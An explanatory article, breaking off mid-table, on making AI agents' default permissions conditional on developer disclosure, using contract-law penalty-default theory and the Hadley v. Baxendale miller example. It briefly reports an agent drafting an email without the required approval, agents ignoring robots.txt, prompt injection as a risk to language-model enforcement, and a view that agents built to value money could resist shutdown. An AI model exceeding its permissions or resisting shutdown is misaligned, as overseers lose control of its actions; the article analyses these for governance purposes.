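# Restrictive Default Permissions for AI Agents as a Way to Force Disclosure

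## AI agent permissions and the proposal to use them to obtain information

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, with limited human direction. Its permissions determine which of these actions it may take. Companies normally set permissions for security, but a less familiar proposal would use them to obtain information. An agent would start with narrow permissions, which would widen only after the companies behind it had disclosed what it will do. The idea comes from contract law, where a rule that the better-informed party dislikes can push that party to reveal what it knows to escape the rule. Lawyers call such a rule a penalty default. *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied the idea to AI systems.

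### Agents and the people around them

Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search the web, query a calendar, send an email or run a command. Suppose a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model picks a weather tool, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks a spreadsheet tool, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete. Nobody specifies this sequence in advance, and the same instructions can lead to different tool calls when the context or the model changes.

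*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of an agent. The system must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, change its environment directly and cope with vague instructions. The index documents 30 widely used products that met this definition at the end of 2025.

The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent. These can be two companies, since almost all of the 30 products run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The *deployer* is the business or public body that puts the agent to work for itself or its customers, and the *user* is the person who gives it tasks. *Third parties* are outsiders affected by the agent, such as people who receive its emails or run the websites it visits. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), they are central to the law of agency,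 and computer scientists have given them too little thought. A harmed user can switch to a competitor, but third parties, as LawAI points out, have no market leverage.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between an AI system's capabilities, affordances and permissions. A *capability* is what the system could do under ideal conditions. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity that lets it act on the world, such as a connection to a mail server. A *permission* is the authority to use a capability through an affordance. For example, an agent that can read posts on a social media site may lack permission to publish there. An agent may also have permission to publish without any way to reach the site.

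Developers often try to enforce an agent's permissions by writing safety instructions into the text that the model reads. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies these instructions, so text that arrives later can override them. The software around the model can enforce a restriction more firmly by blocking the tool from running.

### Kinds of permission and who sets them

Permission to read data covers mailboxes, files and customer records. It seems the mildest kind, but it becomes riskier when the agent also has web access, because a single web request can send data out. Permission to send messages lets an agent contact third parties directly. Permission to spend lets an agent like the kind described in Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) compare prices on booking sites and pay with stored card details. Permission to run code is the broadest in practice. Stix and colleagues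 observe that an agent allowed to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

Delegation, in which one agent hands part of a task to another, multiplies the permissions the first agent holds. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the simplest case, in which two agents with permission to make one purchase each will make two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that a delegating agent pass on only the access the sub-task needs, and that agents with a low trust rating have a limit on the value of their transactions.

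Wei and Xiong conclude more generally that permissions usually name an interface, such as the mail-sending tool, while people care about effects: which data the agent read, who it disclosed the data to, what it changed and how much it spent. Permission to use a mail tool does not limit which mail the agent sends. Prohibitions are weakened by the same gap, since an agent that cannot send email can still send a message if it can fill in web forms.

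Several parties can set the *default permission*, the one an agent has until someone changes it. Developers set most defaults, and their choices differ. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent Comet proceeds on its own once a task has begun. Deployers set other defaults. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose operators configured every coding agent to edit files freely inside the user's project directories, but to ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a job.

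An operating system controls which files and devices a program can reach, and Apple has used that control to restrict phone apps by default. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state what automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Staufer and colleagues found an explicit commitment to respect the file for the crawlers of only six of the 30 products, and agents that act for a user often ignore it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can block automated visitors.

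Laws could also set default permissions, but official texts so far are mostly advisory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tells organisations to define agents' limits and permissions at the design stage. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, recommends "least-privilege" permissions, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

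### How existing permission systems work

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed the field as of early summer 2026, reviewing 21 papers and systems that let permissions vary by user and trying out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They focused on individual users because a developer's single rule may not suit everyone. For example, a developer might block an agent from sending passport details to any site except recognised airlines. This rule would fail both the customer of a small travel agency and the person who never wants the details sent.

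The 21 designs vary widely in how a user specifies a policy. In five, the user specifies nothing, and a language model predicts the right permissions from the request or its context. Six accept instructions in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". The rest use security labels, structured rules or, in one case, any program the user writes. Twelve designs enforce the policy predictably, through ordinary code or by asking the user about each decision. Most of the others rely on a language model for enforcement, which leaves them open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None comes with a formal proof that its enforcement works. Revocation is the weakest part, since only six designs clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those only between sessions.

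The commercial agents do better on later changes, with some odd gaps.

| Agent | How the user sets permissions | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each type of action | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Prompts during the task | An old session keeps its folder access, and the app offers no way to revoke it |
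| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of every action that a permission covers | The user cannot turn the prompts off or approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | No settings | It opened Gmail freely, which needs permission in chat mode |
| Codex (desktop) | Prompts by default, with an optional automatic reviewer that is off by default | The reviewer covers every tool in the session or none |

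Michael and Roesner reproduced the email-draft result at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The breach is small because the draft is not sent, but it shows that the permission shown on screen can differ from the one in force. Because all five products are closed source, outsiders can detect such differences only by testing. The survey also criticises permission prompts, which people tend to approve unread when there are many.

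The most telling result for the disclosure proposal is that all but one of the survey's 21 designs assume that the agent's provider is benign. They protect users from hidden instructions, faulty tools and the model's own mistakes. The survey's classification has no category for a permission that depends on the developer disclosing something.

### From a safety setting to a disclosure rule

A *default rule* applies unless the parties choose otherwise, while a *mandatory rule* applies whatever they choose. The same restriction can be mandatory for one party and a default for another. For example, the approval prompts in ChatGPT's chat mode are mandatory for users, who cannot switch them off, but a default for OpenAI, which could remove them in its next update.

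Suppose an office agent handles correspondence and purchasing for a medium-sized firm. On installation it can read the firm's email and draft replies, but it cannot send anything or spend money until its developer discloses specified facts, such as how often in testing it sent confidential material to the wrong person or obeyed instructions planted in incoming mail, and whether the developer earns commission from any of the sellers it buys from. The *disclosure condition* specifies these facts and who must receive them. The restriction is a default for the developer, who can lift it by meeting this condition, but it has to be mandatory for the firm and its staff until then. Otherwise an employee could easily lift it and the developer would never need to disclose anything.

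A security engineer might install the same agent with the same restrictions for a different reason. Engineers usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The principle is awkward to apply to agents because, as Wei and Xiong point out, the access an agent needs depends on a plan that the model has not yet chosen. An agent could draft a report from records on the firm's own machines or send those records to an outside analysis service, and only the second plan requires permission to send data outside the firm. Still, least privilege allows whatever access the task requires, so if the office agent's job is to send routine replies, it can send them.

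An information-forcing default withholds the permission to send because the job needs it, and the restriction gives developers a reason to disclose only if they want that permission. A safety default should end when the risk is low enough or someone has accepted it, while an information-forcing default should end when the facts are disclosed, even if they are unflattering. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a borderline case. It would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks based on verifiable attributes such as a current safety certificate. Evidence unlocks the permission there too, but the purpose is to let reliable agents work with less friction.

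### The argument in five premises

For the restriction on the office agent to produce useful information, five things have to be true:

1. The developer or the deployer knows something about the agent that others lack.
2. The restriction costs them enough to matter.
3. The restriction holds until they disclose.
4. Disclosure is their cheapest way out.
5. Others can check what they disclose, and use it.

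There is good reason to suspect an imbalance of knowledge about AI agents. Kolt (2026), who applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents, lists information asymmetry among the main problems they raise, alongside discretionary authority and loyalty. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety-related topics for each of their 30 products and found none in 135 of 240 cases. In those cases, the developer may have kept test results private or may never have run the test, and a restriction can draw out only what someone knows or can find out. Knowledge may also be divided between companies. Staufer and colleagues note that when a business builds its own agent on a software company's platform, the software company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

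The restriction has to cost a company money, because an agent has nothing to lose. An earlier version of Kolt's article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), argues of punishment in general that agents do not by default value money or freedom, and that building them to do so could set them against their owners or lead them to resist being shut down. An office agent that cannot send email should sell for less than one that can, and the lost revenue puts pressure on the developer to disclose. The amount of pressure depends on the customers. A law firm that wants a person to read every letter before it goes out would hardly notice the restriction, so the developer could keep selling to such firms without disclosing anything.

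The restriction's effectiveness depends partly on engineering. ChatGPT's remote browser could open a mailbox that chat mode could reach only with permission, and a developer whose agent had a similar workaround would feel little pressure to disclose. Even a technically sound restriction fails if the developer would rather evade it than disclose. The developer might persuade the deployer to sign a waiver, rename sending as "scheduled drafting", or move the function into a separate product that the rule does not cover. Because disclosing bad test results can drive away buyers and invite lawsuits, the rule has to make these alternatives even less attractive than disclosure.

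The information developers disclose must be useful. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reports that an outside firm carried out penetration testing, a simulated attack, on its product. Staufer and colleagues could find neither the method nor the results, and knowing only that a test took place is of little use to a buyer. They found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 products. It also matters who sees the information. A firm choosing an office agent could compare error rates across developers, if the developers measured them in the same way. A supplier who received a mistaken order from that agent would never see the figures, and would benefit only if the firm, an insurer or a regulator acted on them.

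## How a penalty default works: Hadley v. Baxendale and the Ayres-Gertner model

The lawyer Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that when a commercial contract doesn't address the issue in dispute, a court should sometimes apply a penalty default rather than follow the usual advice and supply the term the parties would have chosen.

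### Why contracts have gaps

No contract spells out each side's rights and duties in every possible situation, so the law needs default rules to fill the gaps. Courts cannot avoid choosing a default by refusing to enforce incomplete contracts. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law* that this refusal would itself be a default rule, under which the parties owe each other nothing.

The standard explanation for gaps in contracts is transaction costs, such as lawyers' fees and negotiating time. A bakery and a flour merchant could agree in advance on who bears the loss if a flood closes the road between them, but a flood is so unlikely that the negotiation would cost more than it is worth. If every gap arose this way, the law would serve the parties best by guessing what they would have agreed. Lawyers call this the "would have wanted" approach, and it leads to *majoritarian defaults*, set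 at what most parties would have chosen. Craswell gives two economic arguments for it. When negotiation is too expensive to happen, the parties are left with the law's default, so it should be an efficient one. A default that suits the parties also saves them the expense of negotiating when they could have done so.

Even on these terms, the rule a minority prefers can be the cheaper default if the majority can easily contract around it. Suppose 60 of every 100 pairs of parties prefer rule A and would each spend 1 to write it into a contract, while the other 40 prefer rule B and would each spend 10. If A is the default, the 40 pairs spend a total of 400, compared with only 60 for the other pairs if B is the default.

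Ayres and Gertner's more basic objection was that parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose. One reason is that a court will fill the gap later at public expense. Another is *strategic withholding*. A party may know something that, if disclosed, would make the deal more valuable overall but worsen its own terms, so it keeps quiet and takes a larger share of a smaller gain. The "would have wanted" approach makes this easier, because a party loses nothing by staying silent if the law will give it a reasonable term anyway.

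A penalty default is a term that at least one party would not want. Ayres and Gertner proposed using such terms to make the parties inform a court or another third party, or to make one party inform the other.

### Informing the court: a quantity of zero

Suppose a farmer and a wholesaler sign a contract for apples but forget to write down the number of crates. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a court can replace a missing price with a reasonable one, but it generally cannot enforce a sale beyond the quantity in the written document. If the document gives no quantity, the default is in effect zero, and the farmer and the wholesaler have no enforceable contract.

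The "would have wanted" approach cannot explain this rule, since nobody signs a contract to exchange nothing. Ayres and Gertner explained it by asking who can supply the missing term most easily. A court can look up the market price of apples, but to work out how many crates the wholesaler meant to buy, it would have to reconstruct the wholesaler's orders, storage and plans, perhaps years later. The parties could have written down the number in a few seconds, and the threat of getting nothing makes them do so.

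Craswell classes the zero-quantity rule as a "formality", a term he takes from the legal scholar Lon Fuller. A formality pushes the parties to state their intentions in a form courts can easily recognise. It need not disadvantage either side, and almost any fixed quantity would work if the parties could easily learn it. Zero has a practical advantage because nobody can breach an obligation to deliver nothing, so courts never have to measure damages.

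### Informing the other party: the miller and the carrier

Penalty defaults of the second sort have to disfavor the better-informed party, because their purpose is to make that party disclose what it knows. Sometimes that party knows the law better. In Craswell's example, the law gives a buyer only a small payment if the seller breaks the contract. The seller knows this, but the buyer believes the payment is large and so buys too little insurance. If the large payment were the default, a seller who wanted the small one would have to write it into the contract, and the buyer would learn about it by reading the contract.

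More often the party knows something about its own circumstances. The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1854. According to Conway-Jones (2016), in *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History*, the City Flour Mills in Gloucester Docks had been built for Joseph and Jonah Hadley in 1850. In May 1853 the crankshaft of the mill's steam engine broke, and the Hadleys had to send it to the manufacturers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. They used Pickford & Co., a carrier whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale. Pickford's clerk said that a shaft handed over by noon would arrive the next day, and the Hadleys paid £2 4s. for carriage. Through Pickford's neglect the shaft arrived late, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the Hadleys sued for their lost profits.

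A jury found for the Hadleys, but the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. Baron Alderson set out a two-part rule. A party that breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise naturally from the breach, "according to the usual course of things". It must also pay for losses that both parties, when they made the contract, could reasonably have contemplated as the probable result of breaking it. Unusual losses therefore count only if the customer has told the other party about the special circumstances behind them. The Hadleys' lost profits met neither part of the rule. Alderson reasoned that a miller who sends away a broken shaft may well have a spare, or may have other machinery out of order, so a late delivery would not usually be the reason a mill stood idle.

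Alderson also gave a reason close to the economic one. He wrote that if the carrier had known of the special circumstances, the two sides might have agreed special terms for damages, and "of this advantage it would be very unjust to deprive them". He was concerned with fairness to the carrier, which would otherwise bear a risk it had no chance to price. The economic reading focuses on the miller, who has a reason to mention possible losses if he knows that the law will not compensate unmentioned ones. By the time *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (Johnston, 1990) appeared, this was the established economic account of the case, and American judges were starting to adopt it.

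The facts of the case don't fit this account neatly. According to the published report, the Hadleys' employee told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. Alderson nevertheless treated the Hadleys as having communicated only that they were millers and that the shaft came from their mill. If the report is right, they lost despite disclosing most of what the rule is supposed to make parties disclose. A rule that rewards disclosure has to define what counts as disclosure, and a remark to a clerk may not be enough.

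### The model with known types

Ayres and Gertner's model has two types of miller. A low-damage miller loses little when a delivery is late, perhaps because it owns a spare shaft, and a high-damage miller loses a lot. Each miller knows its own type, but the carrier knows only how common each type is.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Shipping a shaft costs the carrier 20. The chance of delay is 0.20, but spending another 10 on precautions lowers it to 0.05. A delay costs a low-damage miller 50 and a high-damage miller 400, and 4 percent of millers are high-damage. Carriers compete, so the price of a shipment equals the carrier's expected cost, including any compensation it will have to pay. Millers care only about their average costs, so they value insurance only for the money it pays out.

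Suppose first that the carrier can tell low-damage millers from high-damage ones and compensates every loss in full. Precautions cost 10 and reduce the chance of delay by 0.15. For a low-damage miller, they save only 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 in expected losses, so the carrier skips them and charges 20 + 0.20 × 50 = 30. For a high-damage miller, they save 0.15 × 400 = 60, so the carrier takes them and charges 20 + 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 50. Each shaft gets the right amount of care, and each miller pays the expected cost of its own shipment.

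### The Hadley default and the decision to speak

Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier owes only the ordinary loss of 50 unless the miller has disclosed that the loss could be higher. If the miller says nothing, the carrier therefore takes no precautions and charges 30. This suits low-damage millers, so they have no reason to disclose anything.

A high-damage miller who stays silent also pays 30, but has a 0.20 chance of losing 400 and recovering only 50. This adds an expected loss of 0.20 × 350 = 70, which brings the expected cost of the shipment to 100. If the miller spoke up, careful carriage with full compensation would cost 50. The difference of 50, f_H in the model, is the inefficiency cost that a high-damage miller bears by staying with a default designed for the other type.

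Speaking up has a cost too. The miller has to explain its circumstances, perhaps prove them, and negotiate a special term. Call this contracting cost c_H. A high-damage miller leaves the default when

f_H > c_H.

If c_H is 10, every high-damage miller speaks, because spending 10 saves 50. The carrier can then infer that the 96 percent of millers who say nothing are low-damage, so it learns every miller's type. Economists call this a *separating* outcome because the millers' choices reveal their types.

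### Why full compensation can hide the difference

If the carrier had to pay whatever the delay costs, high-damage millers would have no reason to identify themselves, because they would have the protection they want without asking. That is a drawback of the rule, even though it might seem simpler and fairer.

If no miller discloses its potential loss, the carrier has to charge them all the same price. The average loss from a delay is 0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × 400 = 64. Precautions would save 0.15 × 64 = 9.6 per shipment and cost 10, so the carrier takes none. Its price is 20 + 0.20 × 64 = 32.8. A high-damage miller pays 32.8 and collects 400 if the shaft is late. If it disclosed its higher loss, its price would rise to 50, so it saves 17.2 by staying silent.

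A careless shipment for a high-damage miller costs 100 in carriage and expected losses, and a careful one would cost 50, so disclosure would save 50 overall. The miller strategically withholds the information because it gains 17.2 by staying silent. Low-damage millers subsidize it, because each is charged 2.8 more than its shipment costs.

The low-damage millers could end this by identifying themselves and accepting a cap of 50 on their compensation in return for the old price of 30. If no miller has yet identified itself, the first low-damage miller to contract out of the default would save 2.8, so it will do so only if its contracting cost, c_L, is below 2.8. If c_L is higher, both types stay with the default and the carrier can't tell them apart, which economists call a *pooling* outcome.

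| Outcome | Cost to a low-damage miller | Cost to a high-damage miller | Average per shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier knows each type | 30 | 50 | 30.8 |
| *Hadley* rule, high-damage millers speak (c_H = 10) | 30 | 60 | 31.2 |
| *Hadley* rule, nobody speaks | 30 | 100 | 32.8 |
| Full compensation, nobody speaks | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |

Under full compensation, 4 shipments in 100 go without precautions that would have saved 50 each, an average loss of 2.0 per shipment. Under the *Hadley* rule, 4 millers in 100 spend 10 each on disclosure, an average of 0.4 per shipment. The *Hadley* rule therefore wastes a fifth as much, even though it looks harsher. It also leaves high-damage millers worse off than full compensation does, at a cost of 60 instead of 32.8, because other millers no longer subsidize them.

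Pooling can also lead a carrier to take too many precautions. If 5 percent of millers were high-damage instead of 4, the average loss from a delay would rise to 67.5, and a carrier that could not tell the types apart would find precautions just worth taking. It would then take them for every shaft, including the 95 percent that do not need them. That would waste 2.5 on each low-damage shipment, or about 2.4 per shipment on average, compared with 0.5 for separation under *Hadley*.

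### When the other default is better

The *Hadley* rule is not best in every market. Much of its advantage comes from requiring only 4 millers in 100 to speak, while separation under full compensation requires 96. If speaking costs everyone the same, the rule that relies on the smaller group will usually be cheaper. But suppose a low-damage miller can identify itself by ticking a box, at a cost of 1, while a high-damage miller has to open its accounts, at a cost of 30. Low-damage millers then readily leave the full-compensation default, since 1 is less than 2.8, and separation costs 0.96 per shipment. Under *Hadley* it costs 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, so full compensation is the better information-forcing rule. Ayres (2003) later concluded from the work with Gertner that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in contracting costs.

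Separation can also cost more than it saves. Suppose c_L is 2.5. Each low-damage miller still gains by leaving full compensation, since it pays 30 + 2.5 = 32.5 instead of 32.8. But when they all leave, they spend an average of 2.4 per shipment across the market to remove a loss of 2.0. They leave anyway because most of each miller's saving is the subsidy it no longer pays to high-damage millers, which is a transfer and not a saving for the market as a whole. Craswell describes the general problem as socially excessive signalling.

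At about the same time, Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) formally modelled the *Hadley* rule in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*. Johnston reads their paper and Ayres and Gertner's as reaching a similar result, that under some conditions only a limit on liability is efficient, because without it the information is never disclosed. But Craswell also cites Bebchuk and Shavell for the caution that the gains from correcting an imbalance of knowledge may not cover the cost of communicating.

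The information also has to change what the carrier does. Craswell notes that a business serving a mass market may be unable to adjust its service or prices for individual customers. In the example, suppose the carrier cannot give one shaft special care. Full cover for a high-damage miller would then cost 20 + 0.20 × 400 = 100, which the miller already bears by staying silent. So f_H falls to zero, and nobody would pay anything to disclose. Pickford could apparently have given the shaft special treatment, because the report of the case mentions a "special entry" to hasten delivery.

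Competition also affects whether the miller discloses. Suppose Gloucester has only one carrier. If a miller explains its position, the carrier learns that careful carriage is worth up to 100 to the miller and can charge close to that, though the service costs only 50. A miller that expects a price above 90 does better to say nothing and save the 10 it would spend on explaining, even though careful carriage would still be worth more than it costs to provide. Craswell gives this as a reason why buyers facing a seller with market power may hide how much they have at stake, and Johnston bases a wider objection to the theory on bargaining incentives of this kind.

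### The limits Ayres and Gertner recognised

Ayres and Gertner favored penalty defaults only in some cases, because a penalty can only prompt a party to talk about something it has thought of. If neither the miller nor the carrier has imagined that a flood might close the road, a harsh default for floods will not make them discuss it, and when a flood comes they will be bound by a term that suits neither of them. The case for supplying the term the parties would have wanted is much stronger for contingencies they did not foresee. It is also much stronger when the parties knew about the problem but forgot to deal with it. Craswell counts the risk of such forgetting among the drawbacks of any default that parties are meant to replace.

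The penalty also has to exceed the cost of speaking. In the miller example, the penalty is 50 and speaking costs 10, so high-damage millers speak. If speaking cost 60, they would stay silent and bear the penalty, the carrier would learn nothing, and the market would lose 2.0 per shipment, the same as under pooled full compensation. A penalty that is too weak leaves people with a bad term and produces no information, which can be worse than an ordinary majoritarian default. Raising the penalty would make these millers speak, but it would also hurt any miller that stayed silent by mistake. A rule that penalizes people for keeping knowledge private may also discourage them from acquiring it.

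Ayres and Gertner's last worry was opportunism, which arises when a penalty on one party is a windfall for the other. Suppose a lawmaker wanted carriers to reveal how often they deliver late, and so made them owe 1,000 for any delay unless the contract set another figure. If a carrier forgot to set one, a low-damage miller, which loses only 50 from a delay, would make a net gain of 950 from a late delivery. The miller would then have good reason not to mention the missing clause, and perhaps to be vague about the delivery address.

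A party who knows about the zero-quantity rule can exploit one who doesn't, even though the rule seems to penalize both equally. A farmer who notices that the contract gives no number of crates may not mention it. If the price of apples falls before the harvest, the farmer delivers and collects the higher contract price from a wholesaler who believes the deal is binding. If the price rises, the farmer points to the missing number and sells the apples to someone else.

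## Disputes over whether penalty defaults exist and work

In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Adler (1999) suggested that the idea of a "penalty default" had risen "too high, too fast", and reported that more than a hundred articles had already quoted Ayres and Gertner's term. A 2006 symposium on default rules in the *Florida State University Law Review* (Volume 33, Issue 3) opened with three articles about whether penalty defaults exist and whether anyone needs them.

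### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

*There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (Posner, 2006) makes a claim about existing law, so a legislature could accept the claim and still enact a penalty default. But if Posner is right, the theory loses its working examples, including *Hadley*.

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults exist and should exist. He defined a penalty default as any rule that induces parties to reveal information they would otherwise keep private, and argued that contract law has many. He began with a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans. A lender who wants to charge more has to say so.

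Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *Default Rule Project*, object that this definition is too broad, because parties reveal something whenever they change a default rule. A bakery that contracts for flour to arrive at five in the morning, when the default is delivery at a reasonable hour, reveals that it starts work early, but nobody would call that default a penalty. Schwartz and Scott would reserve the term "penalty default" for rules that prompt disclosures that help a party perform the contract more efficiently, as when a carrier learns which shafts need special care. The Wisconsin statute fits this narrower definition poorly. A borrower who sees the higher rate can usefully look for another lender, but the lender learns nothing that would improve the loan.

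The zero-quantity rule does better. It resembles the broader doctrine of indefiniteness, under which courts refuse to enforce a contract too incomplete for them to supply a remedy. Schwartz and Scott call penalty defaults written by law drafters a "null set", yet they describe the indefiniteness doctrine as information-forcing and say that commercial parties accept it. A court can apply the doctrine without knowing anything about the trade, because it leaves the parties to supply the missing terms.

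*Hadley* itself is harder to classify. In the economic model, the rule caps compensation at an ordinary customer's loss, but the court in 1854 excluded the Hadleys' lost profits as a category. Adler shows that later courts have applied both versions, and some have divided lost profits into ordinary and unusual kinds. In *Florafax v. GTE* (1997), a company that took flower orders sued its telemarketer for lost sales. The Oklahoma Supreme Court let the company recover for sales lost through a partner business, but only because the telemarketer had known it would be serving others too.

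The difference affects how much the carrier learns. Adler points out that every shipper has some chance of losing business when a delivery fails. If the law excludes all such losses, ordinary customers also have a reason to ask for more cover, and the carrier can no longer identify the unusual ones by their requests. So *Hadley* works as the model describes only in courts that read it as a cap.

### Maskin's discount for customers who speak

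Maskin (2006), in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, asked whether theory gives any reason to want penalty defaults and left it to others to say what the law is. Schwartz and Scott describe his alternative, in which a carrier gets information from its customers by offering a small price cut.

Under a rule of full compensation, a high-damage Gloucester miller stayed silent because speaking would have raised its price from 32.8 to 50. Maskin's carrier promises that speaking will never raise the price. It charges 32.8 to a miller who says nothing and, for example, 32.7 to any miller who states what a delay would cost, whatever the figure. High- and low-damage millers receive full compensation either way, so both take the discount. The carrier then knows which shafts need care without anyone having to negotiate a special contract, and its average cost falls to 30.8, which more than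 covers the discount.

If the scheme works, parties can sometimes get the benefit of a penalty default without the penalty. Schwartz and Scott ask whether it would still work if credible announcements were costly. In the example, the carrier can afford a general discount of at most 2, which would not persuade a miller to spend 10 on proving its losses. The carrier could afford a larger discount for high-damage millers alone, since there are few of them, but this would give low-damage millers a reason to lie.

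The scheme also relies on full compensation. A miller who recovers all his losses has no reason to care whether the shaft is late, and so no reason to exaggerate. Real compensation rarely covers the trouble of suing or the loss of customers who don't come back. Because of those uncovered losses, a low-damage miller does better to claim a loss of 400 and get careful carriage at the same price, so the carrier would have to start asking for proof.

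The carrier must also keep its promise about the price. Johnston's *Strategic Bargaining* says that a customer in an ordinary negotiation tries to persuade the supplier that she cannot pay much, which gives her a reason to hide how much she values the service. A fixed price removes that reason only if customers trust it to stay fixed. A carrier without competitors would be tempted to use this year's announcements to set next year's prices. If the carrier has competitors, a rival could offer low-damage millers a price of 30 in return for a cap of 50 on their compensation. Those millers would leave if arranging this cost them less than 2.7, and the first carrier could then no longer afford to charge everyone the same.

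### Why a costly customer may accept the penalty

In the standard model, a high-damage miller gains nothing from the *Hadley* cap. It accepts the cap only if disclosing its high damages costs too much, or if it fears that a carrier with market power will exploit the information. Adler showed that the miller may stay silent even when disclosure is free and carriers compete.

The standard model assumes that a late delivery is certain to cause each type of customer a known loss. Adler made the loss uncertain. In his example, a failed delivery gives a low-value customer a 60 percent chance of losing 100 in business, and a high-value customer a 90 percent chance of losing 200. The default caps compensation at 100. High-value customers are still more expensive to serve under the cap, because their claims average 90 for each failed delivery, compared with 60 for low-value customers. While the carrier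 cannot tell them apart, both pay a price based on the average claim, so low-value customers subsidize high-value ones. A high-value customer that asks for full cover reveals its type and loses the subsidy.

This example combines Adler's losses with the earlier shipping figures. Carriage costs 20, precautions reduce the chance of failure from 0.20 to 0.05, and 4 percent of customers are high-value. Suppose precautions now cost 25 and asking for more cover costs nothing.

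| Cost to a high-value customer | Silent under the cap | Asks for full cover |
|---|---|---|
| Price of carriage | 32.24 | 54 |
| Expected loss without compensation | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 50.24 | 54 |

The customer stays silent and saves 3.76. Careful carriage would still have been the better service, because it costs 54 in total and careless carriage costs 56 once everyone's losses are included. But the customer would gain only that difference of 2 by speaking and would lose a subsidy of 5.76. If precautions cost 10, careful carriage would cost 39 and the customer would ask for it.

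Sometimes only some high-value customers speak. Suppose precautions cost 23 and half the customers are high-value. Speaking is then worth 4 to each high-value customer, but the subsidy is only 3 because there are fewer low-value customers to pay for it. As high-value customers leave, the subsidy for those who remain grows. It reaches 4 when they make up a third of the customers still under the cap, and then nobody gains by leaving. The model can't be used to predict which customers will have left, and Adler doubts that real markets would settle at such a point.

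To predict whether a cap would separate the types, a lawmaker would need to know the full range of losses that each type expects, which Adler calls potentially a "heroic task". If the lawmaker gets this wrong and everyone stays with the capped default, the result is usually worse than under full compensation, which gives the carrier a reason to take care in proportion to everything at stake, including losses above the cap.

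Adler considered paying every victim of a breach a fixed sum equal to a low-value customer's average loss. High-value customers would then collect no more than anyone else, so they would lose their subsidy and disclose their value. But a customer that has lost nothing may invent a breach to collect the money, and one that no longer needs the delivery may demand too much for agreeing to cancel it.

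He also extended the argument to parties who are costly because they are likely to break a contract and not pay the damages. They too benefit when others cannot tell them apart from more reliable parties. As Adler puts it, "one likely to injure others would not freely confess this trait".

Ayres and Gertner replied in the same issue of the journal, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. According to Adler's *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted that customers can pool on a penalty default, even where the party with the private information also has market power. They stressed that such pooling is neither inevitable nor necessarily common, and Adler agreed "emphatically". He had already deleted a remark from an earlier draft that uncertainty about separation favors traditional default rules. He claimed only that penalty defaults are efficient in fewer cases than people had thought, and that where separation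 is doubtful, other considerations may matter more, such as whether both sides know the default.

### What the author of a default would have to know

Schwartz and Scott take the information problem much further in criticizing the committees of professors and lawyers who draft the Uniform Commercial Code and the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. These committees cannot hold hearings, call expert witnesses or pay for studies. To write a good penalty default, they would need to know which terms might be efficient, how the better-informed party would respond to each possible rule, and what it would cost to contract out.

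Schwartz and Scott illustrate this with a shipping market much like the one in *Hadley*, where the default is either low compensation for everyone or full compensation. High-value customers leave the low-compensation default when

v_h − v_l > p_h − p_l + c.

Here v_h and v_l are the high and low valuations, p_h and p_l are the corresponding prices, and c is the cost of arranging a different contract. The left side is what the customer gains from full cover, and the right side is what the customer pays to get it.

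Low-value customers stay with full compensation if the extra care they get from pooling and the trouble they save by not negotiating are together worth more to them than the price increase.

In the standard account, high-value customers opt out of a low-compensation default, but low-value customers don't opt out of a full-compensation default, so only the low-compensation default separates the two groups. If low-value customers would also opt out of full compensation, either default would separate the groups. If, in addition, high-value customers no longer found it worthwhile to speak up under low compensation, only the full-compensation default would separate them.

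| High-value customers leave low compensation? | Low-value customers leave full compensation? | Default that separates them |
|---|---|---|
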